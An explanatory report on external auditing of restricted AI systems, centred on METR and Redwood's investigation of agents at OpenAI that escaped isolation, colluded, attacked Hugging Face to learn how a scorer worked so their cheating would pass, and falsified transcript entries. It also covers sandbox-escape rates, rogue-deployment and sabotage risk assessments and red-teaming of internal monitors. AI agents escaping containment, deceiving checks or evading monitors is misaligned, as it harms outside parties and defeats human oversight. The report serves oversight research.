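# External audits of AI systems under restricted deployment, and whether the auditors can be neutral

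## What is an external audit of an AI system that outsiders cannot freely use?

In an external audit of an AI system, an outside body examines the system, or the organisation running it, against stated questions or criteria. Accountants have long examined company books this way, and testing laboratories do the same for consumer goods, but the practice is new in AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

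The term "restricted deployment" covers AI systems that the public cannot test because they run only inside the company that built them, are available only to vetted customers, or work on closed government networks. By contrast, anyone with an internet connection can put questions to an ordinary chatbot and publish the answers. Restricted deployment is not an established legal category, and the term implies no particular duty.

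The developer is the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. They are often the same. Brundage and colleagues count a system as deployed once a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use by anyone, including the company's own staff. By that definition, a model may be deployed for months before the public hears of it.

### Internal use, vetted customers, government networks

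OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave an example of internal use in July 2026. Its staff had been using an unreleased model, built to work alone for long stretches on hard problems, under limits and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, researchers told the model to post some benchmark results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent over an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and posted them on the public site GitHub. OpenAI suspended access, retrained the model, added monitoring and then restored access. Outsiders could not have found this behaviour by testing because they did not have the model, and the public knows of it because OpenAI chose to write about it.

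Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, restricts access by customer. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that it sells one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations that want it apply through a verification programme. On many subjects, outsiders can learn about Mythos by testing Fable. But when Fable's filters block a request, such as one to write an exploit, a different model answers, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An outsider who tests Fable for dangerous skills therefore learns about the filter and the substitute model, but rather little about Mythos.

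The third form is the government network. At the end of August 2026 the Pentagon added special versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for about three million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI product is approved only for unclassified work and that the approval followed months of security testing. Members of the public can test the ordinary ChatGPT but not the military version.

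In all three cases, the restriction applies to a version and a setting more than to a brand name. OpenAI's staff have also run copies of a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the guardrails off. Asking whether outsiders have tested a model is therefore often too vague to get a useful answer.

A restricted AI system can harm people who are not allowed to use it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared an internal model that causes harm outside the company to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground.

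### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming, incident investigation

People often call any outside look at a model an audit. The word covers several different activities, which are easiest to tell apart by the question each is used to answer.

An evaluation measures what a system can do, or how it behaves, under given conditions. The evaluator typically gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested it on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, and Anthropic counted how often the model used credentials or files placed outside it. Help Net Security reported a rate of 3.1%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This result describes the model's behaviour in those scenarios,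 but does not establish whether 3.1% is low enough or whether Anthropic described the test accurately.

Those further questions belong to an audit, which checks whether what an organisation says is true and whether what it does meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance on those two points. An audit may include evaluations. It may also include verification, which means confirming one specific claim, such as the amount of computing power a company used to train a model. An audit needs a claim or criterion to check against, so an outsider who explores a model without either may learn a great deal but is not conducting an audit.

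Brundage and colleagues use an even stricter definition, reserving "frontier AI auditing" for work based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Most outside work on AI so far does not meet that standard because it relies on public information and public products. The group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do such audits themselves, so the definition is best read as a description of what the young profession hopes to become.

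Red-teaming tests whether a determined adversary can make the system fail. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. One successful attack like this is enough to show that the system can be made to fail, but a failed attempt shows much less, because a better attacker might still get in.

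Incident investigators try to establish what happened in a particular case and why. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names an "internal-only research model" as the main driver. After the incident, METR urged companies to log such events and to have the worst ones investigated for the underlying "motives" of the AI agents, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators work backwards from records, above all transcripts, which show what an AI agent did in one run and sometimes include its written reasoning (its "chain of thought"). Such an investigation can explain one incident well without examining the company's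 ordinary safety practice.

### What changes when nobody can repeat the test

A reader who doubts a published finding about a public model can buy access and run the test again. Companies keep changing their products, so the repeat may not match the original test exactly, but the possibility of being checked still gives people who publish findings a reason to be careful. Readers can't rerun tests on a restricted system, so they have to trust that the auditor was competent, that the company showed the auditor the right things, and that the auditor was free to report them.

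Many of the field's terms describe places where that trust can fail. The scope of an audit is the set of questions, systems, dates and records it may cover. A company that sets the scope can keep an awkward fact out of the report while disclosing everything within the scope. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the hardest version of this, which is confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision.

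An audit's findings can also depend on which checkpoint the auditor saw. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training, and a finding about one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

The kind of access also determines what an auditor can examine. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, as any customer would. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Grey-box access falls between the two and may include the model's chain of thought or samples of internal logs.

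Finally, redaction is the removal of information from a report before publication, usually at the audited company's request. Readers can see where a line has been blacked out, but not where the auditor softened a sentence after talking with the company.

Using more than one auditor can restore some of the outside scrutiny lost when access is restricted, because a finding is more credible when several auditors reach it separately. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. But all three needed the developer's permission, and a sceptic without it still cannot test the model.

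More openness would help only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, because a full account of a safeguard also helps people who want to defeat it, and that understanding the details takes expertise anyway. If they are right, readers will depend on auditors for restricted systems even when companies behave well, and will have to consider the auditors' character when judging their findings.

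### Who does the work

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to assess whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free model use from them. Apollo Research focuses on what it calls scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It became a public benefit corporation in 2026 and also offers a tool for monitoring AI agents, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works on the risk that powerful AI systems purposefully act against their developers, and it advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*.

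Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds open tools for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Faculty is a British AI company whose services include safety testing. The consulting firm Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy Faculty.

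Unlike the other organizations, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes auditing but performs no audits itself. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026, arguing that AI companies should not evaluate their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's aim as helping to set standards.

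Two of the bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI in the United States, belong to governments. Both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, and they sometimes work together. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### Independence and neutrality

People expect auditors to be both independent and neutral, and the two are easy to confuse. An auditor is independent if the audited party has no influence over its method, findings or publication. It is neutral if it applies the same standard to every developer and deployer and follows the evidence, whoever benefits.

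An auditor can be independent without being neutral, or the reverse. Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while another part of Anthropic already had a deal with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses, as NPR reported. That second deal counts against Accenture's independence whatever its evaluators find, but they could still be neutral if they applied the same checklist honestly to every company. A charity would be independent if it took nothing from any AI company, chose its own methods and published what it liked. It would still not be neutral if it called a sandbox escape a warning sign when the model came from a company it distrusted, but blamed a badly built test when the model came from a company it admired.

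An auditing body often has interpretive priorities, meaning that it treats certain risks and kinds of evidence as most important and has a habitual way of reading ambiguous findings. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research all describe their work mainly in terms of AI systems that escape or resist human control. Brundage and colleagues want audits to also cover deliberate misuse, theft of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. An auditor who looks hardest for one of these risks could treat every company alike and still favour the companies whose weaknesses lie elsewhere.

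### From "we are not auditors" to working on site

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team did similar work on Anthropic's Claude. In 2024 METR published a correction for the many people who had taken this work for an audit, saying that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. The projects were informal pilots or research collaborations. A confidentiality agreement covered all the work, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect release decisions.

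METR also said that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Its testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further) to see what more it might do, and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to the limits that had held the earlier versions back. A reassuring result on those versions was therefore weak evidence about the released one. METR wanted formal arrangements and access commitments for outside evaluators, but had none at the time.

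Pre-release testing grew over the next two years. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent in 2025. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises in July and August 2026. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Longer stays by embedded evaluators followed. These are outside assessors who work inside a company for weeks or months with access to some of its internal resources. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with Accenture in September, and OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

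The August visit was a real improvement on the conditions METR complained about in 2024. The investigators received more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, so much material that they had to leave a large part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could also publish, although OpenAI kept the right to redact non-public information. The arrangement was still voluntary. In the autumn, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a document at a meeting with President Trump in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". No law requires them to keep this promise, and its wording lets each company choose whether to invite an auditor or an evaluator.

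## What happens when outside investigators visit an AI company?

METR and Redwood Research published an unusually full record of how they investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, including the dates, data requests and drafts. The break-in resulted from OpenAI's tests of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

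### Seven questions, eighteen days

OpenAI asked the two groups for the analysis, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR had published a proposal for this kind of investigation on 28 July. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, and the investigators started work on site that evening. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR hired as a contractor. METR accepts free model use from AI companies, and in this case it was worth about $400,000.

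METR lists the seven questions in the agreement, which come to this:

1. Which models took part, did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing, and did it intend them for production?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
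6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate to a significant degree, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions closely follow METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI's question was reasonable, and the answer was informative. Perhaps 30–40% of the ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which pushes agents to look for ways to cheat. But this question is also the most likely of the seven to shift attention from the model to the test. None of the seven covers how OpenAI's staff responded to warning signs.

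OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal servers on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators could not check the first statement because the agreement excluded it. Nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later.

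Important events happened before and after those dates. By OpenAI's account, an agent left the first unsanctioned message on 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed such messages, along with forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those findings were. After 13 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and kept compromising it until a security alert exposed them on 19 July. OpenAI is therefore the public's only source for the warning it missed in May.

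The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, any attacks on unrelated targets, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said the investigators learned from the report that on 19 July agents had apparently succeeded at a kind of tampering that the investigators had only seen fail. Their finding was correct for the period they were allowed to study, but not for the whole incident.

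### How two days became six

The visit was scheduled for two days. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board the agents had used. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and a copy of the whole board, with 1.2 million entries, though it arrived late on the last day. They also interviewed about eight researchers. They wrote part of a draft in the building, and OpenAI sent it to the investigators' own accounts the next morning.

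They submitted this first private report on the evening of 1 August. In it they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the records were. OpenAI later explained that it had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the known steps of the intrusion. A search like that tends to miss anything the searcher does not already know about.

On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data. They offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying the full set would take substantial time to put together. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to ask questions and continue the analysis.

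During the second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from the transcripts they had. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three of the agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six, then repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It concluded that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The second private report, which the investigators had sent on 7 August, was therefore based on a minority of the evidence.

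OpenAI shared that figure on 12 August and invited the investigators back to study a fuller set of transcripts. They specified what they would need to verify that the new set was complete, and OpenAI agreed to most of it. On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had touched the message board in the relevant week.

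That brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, alongside more than 70,000 distinct messages and files from the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a particular agent. METR estimates that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it, because parts of many transcripts had been lost.

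The extra data that the investigators obtained after their second visit changed their findings. They discovered that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, and this became one of the report's three main conclusions. They also learned that PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent. They had previously thought it was a stage of some project.

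The investigators sent OpenAI the expanded report on 19 August. OpenAI replied twice with edits and redactions, and the two organisations published their separate reports on 26 August. Forlini counted 91 pages in the outside report and 37 in OpenAI's.

### What stayed out of reach

The internal research model behind the break-in accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not run it. OpenAI (2026) had announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to research, and it told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a defensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it ruled out experiments. A transcript records what an agent did once, in one situation. To learn whether the agent would have stopped if the task had been solvable, or done something worse if given the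 chance, an investigator has to change the situation and run the model again.

The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI's systems because they had no direct access to it, so at several points they relied on the company's word. They saw just one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI assured them that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI also attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, which is some reassurance, but a careful deletion would leave few signs.

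The agents could also have tampered with the evidence, a problem unrelated to OpenAI's willingness to help. By 19 July, the day before the company copied the message board, they had gained enough control of the underlying systems to delete or change what was on it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way but cannot rule it out.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the date, and OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a check. The estimates were accurate to within a few minutes, but could be hours off in stretches with few clues.

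### Letting AI agents read the evidence

There were about 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to several million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. Three people could not have read them all in six months, let alone six days.

The investigators used AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, the model went through every transcript, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and checked what they could against the original transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages,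 and for some of the twelve searches the investigators didn't have time to take in much of the output.

METR openly acknowledges the mistakes. One AI agent left out a large amount of data when it made an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified entries missed those made by the agent that had started the message board, so 96 should be read as a minimum.

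GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The AI agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI agent review the case, and it suggested that the write-up had perhaps made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it.

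This kind of slant is harder to deal with than a missed entry. The investigators can draw another random sample to estimate how many messages they have failed to trace, but they cannot easily measure how much a sympathetic reader has shaped the anecdotes that reach them. The report's findings about scale and sequence are therefore more reliable than its findings about motives and concealment.

GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. The investigators saw no specific case of lying but were not confident they would have caught one. An obvious check would have been to have another company's model review the same material, although that model might share some of the same tendencies.

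METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. Both claims seem right, and the first is a reason to give investigators more time.

### What METR had asked for

METR's proposal of 28 July described the questions a thorough investigation should answer and the access it would require, according to The Decoder's summary. METR's own report identifies which of those topics the agreement with OpenAI left out.

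| METR's proposal | What OpenAI granted |
|---|---|
| Independent researchers lead the investigation or review it in depth | The outsiders led their own investigation, within OpenAI's dates, and did not review OpenAI's |
| Identify the models and the conditions of the incident | Yes |
| Establish which safeguards were active | In part; their effectiveness was out of scope |
| Trace the agents' reasoning, deception and collusion | Yes, within the agreed dates |
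| Find out whether the agents would have done something worse | No |
| Find out whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern | No |
| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training | No |
| Judge whether the planned fixes address those causes | No |
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol was available, mainly for analysis; the main model was not |
| Read complete transcripts | Nearly complete for the message board, by the third visit |
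| Interview staff | Yes, nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | No; training was out of scope |
| Remove parts of the training data and compare results, for an even deeper study | No; training was out of scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, plus time to write |

OpenAI gave the investigators most of what they needed to describe the agents' behaviour but very little of what they needed to explain it, and the explanation came from OpenAI instead. The company reported that unauthorised communication between agents and similar cheating had both become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI believes the communication began because it had trained agents to work together on other tasks, and they carried the habit over. One of its researchers had mentioned this possibility to the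 investigators during their visits, but they were not allowed to pursue it. The explanation is plausible, but only OpenAI has examined the data behind it.

METR had not expected every investigation to meet the full list. In July it acknowledged that a full study could take months and suggested that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The August report is a good example of the narrower kind.

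### Objections, and the case for the visit

Critics were glad that OpenAI had let outside investigators in, but they were angry about the terms. They thought three investigators were far too few, and they asked why the agreement covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which was arguably more alarming. Several objected to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, because if AI systems ever did conspire against their developers, an investigation that relied on one of the conspirators would fail when it was most needed.

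The more basic complaint was about OpenAI's power over the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, could remove non-public information from the report, and will decide whether to invite the same people next time. One critic said that no other industry would call such a report independent, and that OpenAI was getting the good publicity of an outside inquiry without submitting to one. These critics would prefer something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes whether or not the airline agrees.

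The investigators answer that OpenAI was forthcoming. It invited them back twice when it could have let them publish on incomplete records, and it gave them its researchers' time during an emergency. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent and stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that wanting companies to keep allowing outside investigations affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

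The best argument for the visit is that it changed the public account of the incident. OpenAI's first statement, in July, described models that were fixated on solving the test and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of finding one another, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This motive is more disturbing because it involves trying to deceive whatever checks the work. OpenAI's August account, which was informed by the outside investigation, also describes agents preoccupied with the scorer. The outside report also describes the agents' instructions, while OpenAI's technical report, as Forlini pointed out, did not include the prompt.

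The critics are still right that the investigation was not strictly independent, since OpenAI had influence over the scope, the evidence and the text. How much this weakens the findings depends on whether anyone else can check them. Hugging Face could do so to a small extent because it had its own logs. It published its own timeline and reports cutting off the agents on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. If an incident never leaves the developer's network, there is no outside victim with separate records, so an investigator would depend even more on the company's cooperation.

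### Three weeks with an escort

METR and Redwood were running another exercise at OpenAI during the same weeks, from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the aim was to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and to try out a way of giving outsiders deep access to a company's infrastructure. The exercise was not a response to the break-in.

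Each group sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building, and someone escorted them on site, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in October. These rules exist partly because AI companies worry that outside evaluators could carry trade secrets to their rivals. Escorts and company devices probably do little harm to a technical test, where a flaw either works or doesn't. They would matter more in an inquiry into how staff behaved, because an employee may speak less freely when a colleague is in the room.

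The researchers found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. They gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended, and describes the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system while the researchers were there.

METR had used a similar format at Anthropic, where METR staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring, with employees available to answer his questions. By the time METR described that exercise, some of the flaws he found had been patched. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this. The researchers had returned their laptops in August and would have needed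 another invitation to test the patches.

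## How do auditors review a closed system from outside?

An auditor can learn a lot about a closed system without working in the company's offices, as METR and Redwood did for the Hugging Face investigation. The company can give the auditor access to the model, answer written questions, arrange interviews and send internal documents. METR used these methods for its Frontier Risk Report, in which it assessed four companies at once and wrote its own account of the risk. It also used them in a series of reviews of Anthropic, in which it checked whether the arguments in the company's own risk reports were sound.

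### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the AI agents working inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used AI, how it monitored that use and how fast its models were improving. METR combined this with tests of public models, published documents and the results of its three-week exercise against Anthropic's monitoring.

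METR did much of the measuring itself. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed tasks like this that would take a person weeks.

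To judge whether agents would attempt something harmful, METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It relied more on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and on cases where agents cheated in its own tests. This is sensible, because a model that recognises a staged test may behave better than usual. But the finding then depends partly on which incidents the companies noticed and reported.

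METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report, which it released in May. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before its release, and METR made minor edits in response. METR's main conclusion was that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to find and shut them down.

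METR assessed companies rather than individual models. This approach suits the question of whether a rogue deployment could succeed, because the answer depends on the company's monitoring and security as much as on the model's abilities. The same model could be dangerous at a careless company and fairly safe at a careful one. METR had also argued in January 2025 that testing models before public release does not manage risk adequately, because models can be dangerous earlier. An auditor can repeat a company-wide assessment on a schedule, whether or not a release is due, and METR tentatively planned another for late 2026. However, each assessment covers a short period, and a company may finish training a much stronger model the month after it ends.

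### The silent exit

METR let any participating company withdraw from the pilot for any reason, without public notice, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. METR calls this the option to "exit silently". METR prepared the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently have read the findings about itself before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose an auditor assesses ten companies and four have bad results. If two of those four leave the audit before the results are published, the share of bad results falls from 40% to 25%. If all four leave, it falls to zero. Every sentence in the report may still be true, even though no company has become safer.

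Readers can't correct for this if they don't know that anyone left. If the auditor disclosed that two companies had withdrawn, but not which ones or how they had done, readers could at least work out that the true share was between two in ten, if both missing results were good, and four in ten, if both were bad. But the industry has so few leading companies that people would quickly guess who had left, so even an anonymous count would make the exit much less silent. The auditor also has to say nothing about withdrawals when nobody leaves. If it regularly announced that everyone had stayed, the first report without that announcement would reveal that someone had left.

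This bias is a greater problem for the reassuring half of METR's conclusion, which sets a limit on what the agents could do. A company whose agents exceeded that limit would have had the strongest reason to withdraw, so this half is best read as applying to the four named companies, not to the whole industry. The other half, that agents at some companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, would still hold if another company had withdrawn.

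METR offered the silent exit because its work depends on good working relationships with the companies. No law required them to take part, and a company that feared being trapped in an embarrassing process could have refused to start. The same concern affected smaller decisions. METR was slow to challenge redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. As a result, readers learn something about the risk at four companies but very little about which is the most careless.

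METR acknowledges all this and writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It still considers the pilot an excellent step forward, and four competitors let an outsider test their best internal models and publish a conclusion they couldn't veto. An obvious improvement would be to name the participants before the assessment begins, much as medical researchers register trials in advance. Some companies might then decline to join, but the public would know about any that started and didn't finish.

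### Checking the company's own argument

A risk report is a company's written case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that the risk of sabotage from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report that October, with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

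The report covered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, its internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and interviews with key employees. METR also wrote an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected the report's argument to depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm them. In follow-up questions, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona"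 that appeared in early snapshots of the model, and whether any employee had made a whistleblower complaint about the report or the documents behind it. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

For each major claim, METR judged whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was sound and whether it agreed. It agreed with the overall conclusion and with the assessment of all nine pathways, but only "mostly" agreed that the model could not hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic's case relied heavily on the idea that a scheming model would have to think through its plans in writing, where people could read them. METR thought the model might do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence, but METR considered it unlikely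 and did not think such reasoning would lead to significant sabotage risk in a model with such limited abilities.

Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. METR also added new issues between the two versions, so the difference between the counts isn't the number Anthropic fixed. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models and from Opus 4.1.

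These revisions improved the report, but if a company can fix every fault before publication, the public sees only the finished report and a favorable review, and never learns how good the company's reasoning was before an outsider corrected it. METR handled this better in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the original version, dated 11 February, and a revised version, dated 3 March, and recommended reading the review of the original.

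METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but this time it called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour might miss problems if the model could tell it was being tested. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and suspected there was more.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence isn't available for a model used only inside the company that developed it. The closest substitute is the company's own record of incidents, which outsiders can see only if the company shares it. An equally good review of a system under restricted deployment would therefore justify less confidence.

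### A conclusion without enough support

In its harshest verdict, in May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development, based partly on a survey about the use of its models.

METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that matters more in a small sample and that readers of a summary could not easily spot. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research dangerously before it could take over the work completely.

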